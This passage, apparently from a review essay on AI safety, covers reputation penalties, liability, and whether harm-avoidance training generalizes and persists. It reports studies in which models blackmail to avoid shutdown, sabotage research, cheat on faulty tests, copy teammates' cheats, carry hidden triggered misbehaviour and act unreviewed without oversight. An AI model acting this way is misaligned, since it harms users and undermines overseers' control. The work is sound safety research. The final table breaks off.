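where p₁ is the chance that a harmed buyer complains and p₀ the chance that a satisfied one does. A penalty proportional to D would punish honest sellers for mistaken complaints. Yang and colleagues instead lower a seller's reputation, r, which runs from 0 to 1, by

c(1 + kr) · max(0, D − τ).

The threshold τ is slightly above the rate of mistaken complaints, so honest sellers normally lose nothing. The constant c sets the overall severity of the penalty, and the factor 1 + kr makes it heavier for sellers with a good reputation, because buyers check their claims less and report fewer of their lies. Reputation recovers gradually, and sellers with a low reputation make fewer sales.

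Suppose 60% of harmed buyers complain (p₁), 5% of satisfied buyers complain, and the threshold is 7.5%. An honest seller has a complaint rate of 5% and receives no penalty. A seller that harms 20% of its buyers has a rate of 16% and is penalized for the 8.5 points above the threshold. A seller that knew these numbers could harm about 4.5% of its buyers without penalty. As p₁ falls towards 7.5%, that share grows to 100%, and the penalty no longer distinguishes liars from honest sellers.

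In the simulations, honest sellers kept all their sales under this penalty, compared with 89% without the threshold and 91% under a strong flat penalty. The combined cost to buyers and honest sellers was also the lowest of any policy tested, with all four models. When Yang and colleagues told models to exploit the threshold, the models misjudged it and invented far too much. Their reputations collapsed, but they still misled 24–35% of buyers, whereas a perfectly calculating seller would have misled 2.3%. An agent that miscalculates can therefore do more harm than one that responds optimally.

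The lower reputation protected buyers mainly by reducing sales by the models that lied. On its own, it barely changed what the models wrote. They became more honest only when the software added a note, after a fall in reputation, saying that their last change was hurting them and that they should reverse it. If the reminder didn't last, they began inventing attributes again as their reputation recovered. A lasting reminder reduced the share of invented attributes by about 60 percentage points in the two models that had lied most.

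Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interest because the note never mentions honesty. But the note includes an instruction to the model, and no group received the same note without the penalty, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of lost sales from that of the instruction. The method also works only if buyers discover some of the lies. If nobody can tell whether a product is organic, the complaints will miss the harm too.

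### Rules before the act and liability after it

Both designs learn from harm that has already happened, as courts do when they award damages. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares such liability with rules that apply in advance. The choice between them depends on who knows more about the risk, whether those responsible can pay for the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

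The companion paper by Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, makes the comparison exact. People spend an amount x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident. Each person knows how much harm, h, an accident would cause. The regulator knows only how h varies across the population, so it must require the same care from everyone. That is too much for people who pose little danger and too little for those who pose a lot. Under liability, each person minimizes

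x + p(x) · q · min(h, y),

where q is the chance of being sued and y is the person's wealth. Liability makes use of what people know about their own risks. But they take too little care if they might escape a lawsuit or could not pay for all the harm.

In Shavell's numerical example, the harm from an accident ranges from $10,000 to $100,000. With regulation alone, the best rule requires everyone to spend $86.12 on care.

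| Wealth | Chance of being sued | Better method if used alone | Best required spending when combined with liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the first two cases, combining the rule with liability works better than either alone. The rule can be looser than it would be by itself, because liability makes the more dangerous people spend more than the rule requires. In the third case, liability is too weak to make anyone exceed that minimum, so it adds nothing. If everyone were certain to be sued and able to pay in full, liability alone would be best.

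Shavell contrasts this with Weitzman's problem. A tax requires an estimate of harm in advance, whereas a court can measure the harm after it happens. Similarly, a harm term uses the designers' forecast, while liability for deleted files can reflect what the owners lost, even if nobody had listed that loss. LawAI, an organisation that studies law and AI, makes the related argument that liability can work while people still disagree about the size of a risk, but a system of prior approval requires regulators to decide which risks are acceptable.

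Those advantages disappear when the harm exceeds what the responsible party can pay. An article on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that this is one reason the leading AI companies invest too little in safety. It proposes making them jointly liable for catastrophic damage beyond what any one of them could cover. Liability also fails when victims cannot trace the harm to its source, and damages may not replace what they lost.

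A regulator may also know of a danger that the people it regulates underestimate, which strengthens the case for rules. Someone using one disk-cleaning agent might never see it fail, while its developer could learn from thousands of users that a new version often deletes the wrong folder. The developer could then require every agent to keep deleted files for a day. An operator who knows that a disk holds irreplaceable research would still need a reason to do more, such as making a separate backup, and liability for the loss can provide that reason.

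## Does the change carry over to new situations?

Even an accurate harm estimate affects an agent's training only in the situations where it was applied. Suppose designers train the disk-space agent with a harm term until it always takes the careful route, then freeze its weights. Later, a company asks the agent to cut the cost of an online storage account. The fastest way to save money is to cancel a colleague's backups, but the agent never saw a backup service in training. Its restraint carries over if it leaves the backups alone.

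This kind of durability means that an agent still avoids harm after training ends, in situations unlike those where harm was penalized or punished. It is separate from whether the change survives further training, which alters the weights, or the removal of an enforcer, which can happen in a familiar situation.

### Three premises

Designers can't attach a penalty to every harm in advance, so the case for putting harm in the objective depends heavily on restraint carrying over. The argument has three premises:

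- Training with a harm term changes the policy.
- The change is a general disposition to avoid harm, not a response to particular cues in the training situations.
- That disposition governs what the agent does in new situations.

The first premise is the least controversial, since penalties changed what agents did in Safe RLHF, SafeLife and many other experiments. The second is much harder to establish, because a harm term scores actions and not the reasons for them. Suppose the harmful route in training always involved using a delete command on files under another owner's name. A policy of never destroying other people's work would score 7 in every run, and so would a policy of never using the delete command on such files. Only the first policy would spare the backups, but changing the harm weight can't make training favor it, because neither policy ever incurs the penalty.

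In *Training for Alignment*, Gao and Wolitzky (2026) study this problem with an economic model. A trainer prescribes actions in some situations, and the agent follows them there. In other situations, the agent acts on its own bias, which training can shift. The agent picks the new bias that minimizes a weighted average of its losses under the old bias and the new one.

In a simple case, the designers want a risk level of 0 and the agent initially prefers 10. Training covers half of all situations, losses are squared distances, and the two biases have equal weight. If training prescribes 0, the agent's bias moves halfway, to 5, and it acts on that bias in the untrained half. If training prescribes −2, which is more cautious than the designers want, the bias moves to 4. The average squared error over all situations falls from 12.5 to 10, so the designers gain by over-correcting.

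This works only because the agent has a single bias for all situations. If it can have a separate bias for each, it acts as prescribed in the half of the situations it was trained on and stays at 10 in the rest. Gao and Wolitzky find that when any pattern of biases is possible, training has no value beyond the situations it covers. Experiments could test whether real networks behave more like the agent with a single bias or the one with separate biases.

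### Teaching actions or reasons

In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which AI models from several companies faced fictional dilemmas and sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues traced Claude's failures mainly to a gap in its safety training in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Nearly all of that training was conversations, while the dilemmas gave the model tools and let it act. They think that in this unfamiliar setting the model fell back on what it had learned from general text, including science fiction about badly behaved AI.

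The researchers then trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on several sets of examples. They measured how often it misbehaved in three dilemmas, which gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table gives the average rate. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Further training | Amount of data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the harmful option declined | 30 million tokens | 15% |
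| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The second row shows that training on actions alone worked poorly. Claude was trained on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to do almost exactly what the test tempted it to do, but its misbehaviour fell by only a third. Training on answers that also explained the ethical considerations worked far better.

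The advice examples were much less like the test, because the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice, without using tools. They still matched the results of the largest set of test-like dilemmas with one twenty-eighth of the data.

The two kinds of training differed most clearly on a separate automated audit that covered a broader range of misbehaviour. Training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on this audit, while the model trained on advice did best. Anthropic's released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model to use the newer methods. Training on cases like the test can therefore make the test less informative without making the model much safer.

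Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on fictional stories about admirable AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. Together, the stories and documents cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail and many described ordinary difficult conversations.

These results support the second premise, but they don't show exactly what made the training carry over. In the last step of preparing the advice examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. Without that step the misbehaviour rate was 19%, so the choice of topic explains little of the gain. The rewriting may have improved the reasoning, the advice or both. Most of the experiments also trained the model to imitate good answers, whereas a harm term penalizes bad ones. Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects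 from using the same prompts in reinforcement learning, but they give few details.

### A general disposition or many narrow ones

OpenAI researchers came closer to testing a harm term in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). They replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, caution about risk and openness to correction. They compared the resulting model with one that had the same amount of ordinary training. The new model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the gains and three of the losses were statistically significant.

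In a stricter version, the 5% contained only conversations about health. That model still did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating, its score for honest behaviour rose from 0.14 to 0.40. A narrow habit of giving careful medical answers would not explain these gains. Jagadeesh and colleagues also found that prompts telling a model to adopt a harmful character had less effect on the model given the full range of beneficial training, even though its weights didn't change during the test.

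*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports a similar result for imitation training. Narrow training on answers that fit a constitution made a model safer even in categories of harm that the researchers had removed from the training data. But the ethical perspective that did best on familiar cases did not always do best on unfamiliar ones, so designers can't reliably choose a perspective by testing on familiar cases.

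Jagadeesh and colleagues compared safety test results across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5 and found an average correlation between tests of only about 0.11. If restraint were one disposition, a model that did well on one test would usually do well on the others. The correlation is higher than chance would produce, so the tests have something in common, but most of what each one measures seems to be specific to it.

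Surprisingly superficial cues can affect how a model behaves. In one of Kutasov and colleagues' dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) finds that common remedies for bad behaviour can leave it in place but hidden, so that it returns when a cue in the context triggers it. Such a model could pass an ordinary safety test and still cause harm when the trigger appears.

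Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, built the ambiguity of the disk-space example into the training of models that chose ships for trading runs. One version first trained on documents describing dispatchers who obeyed a charter of rules, and another on documents describing dispatchers who maximized profit. Both then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. These examples fit either goal, and the earlier documents determined which one the models followed when the charter and profit later favoured different ships. The first version followed the charter 90% of the time, and the second chose profit 92% of the time.

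However, the effect was fragile. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the first version followed the charter only 13% of the time. It also followed the charter less often as doing so became more expensive, whereas without the conflicting examples its choices had stayed steady at every price.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether models would follow rules they had only read about. The charter had seven rules, and the examples in this test demonstrated five. Models followed those five almost perfectly. A larger model followed the other two 53% of the time and a smaller one 37%, compared with 19% and 26% for models that had never read the charter. The researchers caution that AI companies may use better methods than the public ones tested here.

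Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why* appeared, Anthropic's Lindsey (2026) gave a less hopeful assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up disallowed actions. This is a summary judgment rather than a controlled experiment, but it draws on investigations of real misbehaviour, which fictional dilemmas can't replace. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues show both that some training carries over a long way and, through their failed attempts, that training can easily fail to carry over.

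### From disposition to action

The third premise can fail even when a model has learned the right principle. In conversation, the model that Baines and colleagues trained with 2% conflicting examples endorsed the charter about as often as the model that followed the charter. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, a model often used ideas from the charter in its written reasoning, and sometimes quoted it, but chose the more profitable ship anyway. Asking an agent about its values is therefore a poor test of what it will do.

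*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) separates two assumptions designers make about good behaviour in training: that it extends to new real-world situations, and that it extends to new scaffolds (the software that gives a model tools and lets it act). Claude's failures after conversation-only training are an example of the second assumption failing. Kutasov and colleagues found that adding tool descriptions to training conversations made later behaviour in the dilemmas improve faster, even though the conversations didn't require using the tools.

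A disposition can also carry over too far. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) examines models that learn an acceptable response in one context and repeat it where it is harmful. The training examples include factual descriptions of animals jumping from high cliffs, and the test questions are about people's physical safety. The disk-space agent could make the opposite mistake by learning to leave all old files alone and then refusing to delete a user's own junk.

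### When agents see others cheat and get caught

Punishing one agent might also restrain others that see it happen. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this with programming problems that each contained one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade agents to write code aimed at particular tests and told them to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified.

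When agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, which showed whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected it. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. The model's weights were the same in both settings, so whatever restraint training had given it when working alone did not carry over to this kind of team. Models differed greatly, though. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

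Many agents still cheated after seeing another agent's cheat rejected or punished. When an AI reviewer judged the code, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one cheated themselves. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and the teammate had been penalized cut cheating from 96% to 68%, still far above the rate for agents working alone.

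One explanation is that a rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass a test that no honest solution can pass. The penalty was also vague, since the note gave neither its size nor the chance that the next cheat would get the same response. In the purchasing experiment described earlier, news that another office had paid a specific fine raised compliance sharply. Vaid's results therefore show that visibly rejecting cheats gives weak protection, but a larger, more certain penalty might still deter other agents.

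Cheating carried over to new problems in some conditions. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem 70% of the time, even though the record was now empty, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the effect depended on keeping the first agent's conversation. In networks of 256 agents whose records carried no accepted or rejected labels, cheating spread on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

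A warning from an honest teammate worked better if it came before the system approved the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't label the cheat, and 82% cheated when the record showed it as accepted.

### Expected detection in unfamiliar places

A sanction can work in situations the agent never met in training, because the agent only needs to predict that the sanction will apply. A fine can therefore deter an agent from a harm that nobody trained it to avoid, but only if the agent expects someone to detect the harm.

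On the shared computer, a 10% chance of a fine of 40 was enough to keep the agent on the careful route. On the online storage account, the agent has seen no sign that anyone checks the logs, so it puts the chance of the same fine at 5%. It expects to lose only 2, so it cancels the backups if that gains it 3, even if the real chance of a fine is 50%.

Telling agents what a check covers can have the same effect. In Vaid's study, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that had an empty record and no such statement. Vaid interprets the statement as permission to cheat, but it also told agents that passing those tests was enough for acceptance. Penalizing only what a monitor sees can teach an agent to hide harmful conduct instead of behaving better.

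## Taking the harm term out of the objective

Suppose the disk-space agent has learned the careful route from a harm term, and its designers then delete that term. The deletion doesn't change how the agent behaves on its next run, whereas removing a filter can let a blocked action through at once. The agent's later behavior depends on whether anyone trains it further, and with what reward.

### Three cases

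Removing the harm term after training has stopped does not change the agent's policy, because the term affects behaviour only by changing the weights during training. Training has stopped for almost every deployed agent. Such an agent may still cause harm in an unfamiliar situation, but not because the term was removed.

If training continues on the task reward alone, the best policy changes at once. The fast route scores 10 again and the careful route 7, so training pushes the agent towards destroying the files. The penalty can disappear without anyone deleting the term, because RLVP fades it out on purpose and an adaptive λ can fall to zero. The same problem can arise when a developer trains a model to be safe and a company then trains it further on the company's own tasks.

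Later training may also reward the harm itself. A careless grader might give the agent an extra reward of 5 for every run in which large files disappear, whoever owned them. The fast route's reward would then be higher by 8 instead of 3, and the agent would have a reason to destroy files even when this saved no time.

### How long the careful route lasts

A very small policy shows how quickly training on the task alone can undo what the agent learned. It has two actions and one adjustable number z, called a logit, which sets the probability c of the careful route:

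c = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The average task reward is 7c + 10(1 − c), or 10 − 3c. Exact gradient ascent changes z in proportion to the slope of that average. At a learning rate of 1, z changes at the rate

dz/dt = −3c(1 − c).

The 3 is the fast route's advantage. The factor c(1 − c) is close to zero when the agent almost always takes the careful route, so a nearly certain policy changes very slowly. Starting from a logit of z₀, the careful route falls to 50% after

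t = (2z₀ + e^(z₀) − e^(−z₀)) / 3.

At a starting probability of 90%, z₀ is about 2.2 and t is about 4.4 units of training time. The fall takes 36 units from 99% and 338 units from 99.9%. Each time the fast route is ten times rarer at the start, the agent takes roughly ten times as long to return to it.

With the harm term in place, the careful route scored 7 against the fast route's −5, a lead of 12, so the agent needed only 9 units to go from 50% to 99%. Undoing this takes four times as long because, without the term, the fast route leads by only 3. With a heavier penalty, the agent would have learned the careful route faster, but the later reversal would not have been any faster.

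### Rare actions and exploration

After the harm term is removed, the agent can learn that the fast route scores higher only by taking it. An agent that takes the careful route 99.9% of the time takes the fast one about once in 1,000 runs. If the training software compares attempts in groups of eight, about 99% of the groups contain only careful attempts. Those attempts all get the same score, so the agent learns nothing from comparing them.

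Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, give the general rule that, for policies of this kind, an action's logit moves at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage over the average. They treat the resulting slowness as a defect, because an agent stuck on a poor action is slow to discover a better one, but once the harm term has been removed, the same slowness protects people's files. In one of their examples, an agent that began with a 1% chance of choosing the best of three actions needed over 7,000 updates to escape from a worse one. In an experiment in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), escape took about 8 million updates.

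A third option can even strengthen the careful route for a while. Suppose the agent takes the careful route 98% of the time, does nothing 1.5% of the time and takes the fast route 0.5% of the time. The average reward is 6.91, slightly below the reward for the careful route. Because the agent takes the careful route so often, its logit rises at a rate of 0.088, compared with 0.015 for the fast route. The careful route therefore becomes more likely relative to the fast route at first, even though the fast route has a higher reward.

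Exploration weakens this protection. Designers often add an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping choices unpredictable, so that the agent keeps trying alternatives. With a bonus weight of 3, the probability of taking the careful route would settle at 98.2% while the harm term was in place, instead of approaching 100%. Once the term was removed, that probability would fall to 50% in about 6 units, compared with 21 units from the same starting point without the bonus. Mei and Osband's algorithm also speeds up escape, but does so by giving less weight to actions that are both rare and worse than average. This change would also help an agent return to a harmful shortcut.

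Training on examples removes most of the protection, because the examples supply the action that the agent no longer tries. If every example shows the fast route, z falls at the rate c, which is close to 1 when the agent is almost always careful. The probability of the careful route then falls to 50% after 3.1 units if it starts at 90%, 5.6 if it starts at 99% and 7.9 if it starts at 99.9%. A neural network also uses the same weights for many tasks, so training on something unrelated can change how it handles other people's files. The two-action policy doesn't include this effect, so measuring it requires experiments on real models.

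### Agents that kept most of their safety

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) measures how much safety training survives later training for helpfulness. The experiments used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a second language model simulates the agent's tools. In one task, which is nearly the same as the disk-space example, the user asks the agent to delete files to free as much space as possible, and the agent should infer that it must keep important files.

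Plaut expected to start with safe models and see helpfulness training make them unsafe. But all four models, with 7 to 14 billion weights each, already scored poorly on safety despite their developers' safety training. They tended to act at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. Plaut therefore trained them on safety first and then on helpfulness.

Both stages used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of recorded attempts. DPO makes the better attempt more likely relative to the worse one, and discourages the model from changing much from how it was at the start of the stage. The pairs came from 27 models that had tried every task. Judge models scored each attempt from 0 to 3, separately for safety and helpfulness. Plaut trained on half the tasks and tested on the other half, using a different judge for the test.

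To calculate persistence, Plaut compared three versions of each model:

persistence = (safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only).

If the three scores, in the order they first appear in the formula, were 2.3, 1.5 and 2.5, persistence would be 0.8 / 1.0, or 80%. Persistence of 0% means the model is no safer than one that never had the safety training, and 100% means helpfulness training has not reduced the model's safety.

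On average, 84% of the gains in safety survived helpfulness training, both with the usual limit on how much a model could change and with a looser one. Results for individual models ranged from 64% to 105%, and the values above 100% are probably noise. When Plaut reversed the order, only 11% of the gains in helpfulness survived safety training under the looser limit, and 4% under the usual one. This shows that DPO can erase earlier training, which makes the survival of the safety gains more striking.

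DPO learns from recorded pairs, not from actions the agent happens to try, so the rarity of harmful actions can't explain this result. Plaut suggests that safety and helpfulness may overlap in these tasks, so that a safety-trained model is already close to a good solution for helpfulness. The data also provided little incentive for harm, because helpfulness had almost no correlation with safety across the recorded attempts. In the disk-space example, by contrast, the harmful route always earns more reward.

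Among the trained models, however, gains in safety came with losses in helpfulness, and vice versa. None learned to be both very safe and very helpful, although some of the recorded attempts were both. When one safety-trained model was told to increase a patient's medication but wasn't given the new dose, it asked for the dose instead of guessing. It scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

The study covers one benchmark, one training method and four small models, and Plaut has not ruled out that the helpfulness training was ineffective. The 84% figure is also weak evidence about reinforcement learning on a task reward, where an agent can discover harmful shortcuts that don't appear in any recorded attempt.

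### Why chat models lose safety more easily

Research on chat models has mostly found the opposite. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained two safety-trained chat models on 3,000 harmless examples of following instructions. They then counted how often the models complied with harmful requests and measured a safety margin, based on how well the models withstand such requests after small random changes to their weights.

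| Examples used | Qwen 2.5 7B: margin kept | Qwen 2.5 7B: harmful requests answered | Llama 3.1 8B: margin kept | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2.1% | 100% | 3.2% |
| Random | 73% | 12.7% | 78% | 9.8% |
| Those with the largest gradients | 62% | 18.4% | 72% | 15.1% |
| Those with middling gradients | 83% | 5.8% | 88% | 4.9% |

An example's gradient measures how strongly training on it changes the weights. The examples with the largest gradients were mostly questions with very short answers, unlike the long answers the models usually gave. A difference in style can therefore damage safety even when the content is harmless. Leaving those examples out reduced the damage but did not prevent it.

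The margins of 73% and 78% aren't directly comparable to Plaut's 84% because the baselines differ. Plaut's scale starts from a model with only helpfulness training, while the margin starts from a model that has lost all resistance to attack. Harmful answers rose threefold for one model and sixfold for the other, which shows the loss more clearly than the margins do.

The contrast more likely arises because the studies define safety differently. A safe chat model refuses harmful requests, but training it to follow instructions pushes it towards complying. In most ToolEmu tasks, the request is legitimate and a safe agent checks before acting, which can also make it more helpful. Other researchers have found that helpfulness training makes search agents less safe, but Plaut points out that those researchers also tested harmful requests. The definition of safety may therefore matter more than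 whether the model uses tools.

The training data also differ. Plaut used the same tasks and format in both stages, so the second stage had little of the style mismatch that Bach and colleagues link to lost safety. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

### Do models drift back towards their original behaviour?

During pretraining, a language model first learns to predict a huge body of general text. It learns safety later, from far fewer examples. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose that further training tends to pull a model back towards its pretrained behaviour.

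Ji and colleagues treat the model as a program for compressing text, since a model that predicts text well can store it in fewer bits. Under an assumption about how the data are distributed, they derive that training on a small new dataset worsens the model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining text is 1,000 times larger than the safety data, the fit to the safety data worsens about 1,000 times as fast. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches more.

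They tested the idea by training models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safety training started out safer but lost safety faster, and the decline slowed as they approached their pretrained behaviour. Safety initially fell faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. Because the later examples were unsafe, the test doesn't show how far a model would drift during neutral training.

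Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that models trained to misbehave returned to normal after a few steps on harmless data, just as safe models quickly lost their safety on unsafe data. The length of the first stage of training made little difference. This contradicts the two-action calculation, in which a better-learned habit takes longer to undo.

Huang and colleagues derive a formula that separates the influence of the new data from a rebound caused by the model's own current behaviour. In its simplest version, the rebound is

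−P · Σpᵢ² + (1 − P) · Σqᵢ²,

where P is the probability of a safe answer, pᵢ is the probability of each possible next word given that the answer will be safe, and qᵢ is the same for unsafe answers. A negative value lowers safety. If a safe model always begins a refusal with the same word, the first sum is 1. If it chooses equally among ten words, the sum is 0.1 and the rebound is a tenth as strong.

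Experiments fitted this prediction. Models trained on refusals from a fixed template lost safety faster during later training than models trained on varied refusals, even when that training used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. Designers may therefore make restraint last longer by varying the examples that teach it. The formula applies only to imitation training, and Huang and colleagues could not measure the forces directly in large models.

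They also found that training can still affect a model after it has been reversed. They trained models to be safe, undid this until the models behaved about as they had at the start, and trained them to be safe again. The longer the original training had lasted, the faster the models relearned. If designers remove a harm term and later restore it, it may therefore work faster the second time. Bad behaviour that later training had removed also returned faster, so a model that passes a safety test may still need only a little harmful training to relapse. Ji and colleagues' account does not explain why models that behave alike should relearn at different speeds.

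A larger earlier dataset does not always determine a model's behaviour either. In the ship-choosing experiments by Baines and colleagues, fewer than 100,000 tokens of conflicting examples overrode 190 million tokens of earlier documents, whether those documents favoured the charter or profit. Training without conflicting examples could also weaken the charter's influence. After imitation training on cases where the charter and profit favoured the same ship, a model that had read the charter followed it 34 percentage points more often than one that had not. After reinforcement learning on the same kind of cases, without written reasoning, the gap was only 8 points, and both models mostly chose profit.

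### Later training that rewards harm

Training that directly rewards harm is the hardest test. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, ran this test on versions of gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model whose weights OpenAI has published. They first trained them to follow a constitution of five rules, including one against helping people cause serious harm. They then used reinforcement learning to reward harmful answers to requests disguised in a particular way and penalize harmful answers to undisguised requests.

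| Share of disguised requests answered harmfully | Original model | Models trained on a constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Before the harmful training | 8.1% | At most 1.4% |
| After 60 steps | 82% | 60% |
| After 120 steps | 92% | 85–91% |

The constitution slowed the change but had little effect on the final result. The slowdown did not depend on the rule against harm, since a model trained on a constitution without that rule reached 59% after 60 steps. That model had also answered fewer than 1% of disguised requests harmfully at the start. Both kinds of model may have changed slowly because they rarely gave the answers that training would reward.

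In the two-action calculation, starting at 1.4% instead of 8.1% would make the rise to 50% take about five times as long. The real delay was much smaller, since the models trained on a constitution had passed 50% on average by step 60. Each step included 256 attempts at disguised harmful requests, so even a 1% rate of harmful answers would provide two or three to reinforce.

Khursheed and colleagues tried to prevent this by rewarding adherence to the constitution on the other prompts, but harmful answers still reached 65% after 120 steps. Reminding models of their constitution after the harmful training lowered the rate somewhat, but most of the effect remained.

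In a second experiment, the models were trained on programming tasks they could pass by cheating. The original model's cheating rate on one set of new tasks rose from 3% to 38%, and the models trained on a constitution learned to cheat too. Mixing in conversations where the models were rewarded for following the constitution, including its rule against gaming evaluations, did not reduce the cheating.

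More of the effect of training on a constitution survived in behaviour that the later training did not reward. On short writing tasks unlike the programming ones, the models trained on a constitution still cheated about half as often as the original model. After the training on harmful answers, their rate of lying barely rose, while the original model's increased. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the effects of character training lasted in earlier studies, where later reinforcement learning did not reward the opposite behaviour.

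The models also retained some information about their rules. Their written reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply before 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model. A monitor that reads this reasoning could detect such arguments during training. After the programming experiment, however, monitors caught a smaller share of these models' cheating than of the original model's on one of two benchmarks.

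These results come from a single model with 20 billion weights, and the first experiment rewarded harm far more consistently than a developer would by accident. Accidentally rewarding cheating on programming tasks is a more realistic danger, because it can result from a faulty test.

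## Taking the outside enforcer away

Removing a filter can change what happens on an agent's next run, while deleting a harm term from the objective after training has no effect by itself. If the disk-space agent has come to rely on a filter to replace the fast route with the careful one, it will keep proposing the fast route after the filter is removed, and the fast route will then destroy other people's files.

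### Why the effect should end with the enforcement

The argument that outside enforcement changes behaviour only while it lasts has three steps, and each can fail. The first is that enforcement leaves the agent's policy unchanged. The second is that, without the enforcer, the harmful action again earns the agent more reward than the harmless one. The third is that the agent then takes the action that earns more.

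Outside enforcement leaves an agent's policy unchanged only if it is not applied during training. If a filter blocks the fast route during training without substituting the careful one, the agent learns to avoid the fast route, and what it learned remains in its weights after the filter is removed.

The harmful action may also no longer benefit the agent. During the enforcement, people and other agents may have settled into a convention that each does best to follow as long as the others do. Such conventions can be bad. The Haifa daycare centres may be an example, since lateness there stayed high after the fine ended.

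An agent behind a filter doesn't have to do anything differently for the last step to happen, since a proposal that nobody blocks goes through whether or not the agent knows that the filter has gone. An agent that faces fines has to find out that they have stopped. Suppose an authority has been checking one run in ten and fining the agent 40 for destroying files, then stops without telling anyone. If the agent is still 95% sure that the checks continue, it expects to lose 3.8 by taking the fast route, which is more than the 3 it would gain. It therefore stays careful, and so learns nothing about whether the checks continue. Even an unpunished deletion would be weak evidence that they had stopped, because nine in ten went unpunished before. The agent would need 18 unpunished deletions before its expected loss fell below 3. If it tried the fast route once in 1,000 runs, that would take about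 18,000 runs. An announcement that the checks had stopped would end the deterrent at once.

The enforcer's absence also takes effect quickly when agents can see it. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) found that when the reviewer of a shared workspace was unavailable, language-model agents made unreviewed changes for one another in 58.8% of runs on one benchmark and 95% on another.

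### Docking a spacecraft without the filter

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) ran the most direct test of how agents behave once a safety filter is removed. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, they trained 880 agents with and without run-time assurance, the engineers' name for a safety filter. In the main task, a simulated spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from another and has to come within 20 metres of it at less than 0.2 metres per second. To keep the craft under control, a speed limit of about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres tightens as the two get closer.

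The researchers trained agents to dock a craft under three arrangements: a penalty for breaking the speed limit, a filter that took over when the agent was about to break it, and the same filter with a penalty each time it took over. The filter simulated whether a backup controller could still keep the craft safe. For each arrangement, they trained ten agents from different random seeds using PPO, a widely used on-policy method, and tested each agent in 100 episodes with the filter on and 100 with it off. The table gives the share of episodes that ended in a successful docking and the average number of time steps per episode in which the craft broke a speed rule with the filter off.

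| Trained with | 2D, filter on | 2D, filter off | 2D, steps in violation | 3D, filter on | 3D, filter off | 3D, steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.73 | 0.27 | 144 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 149 |
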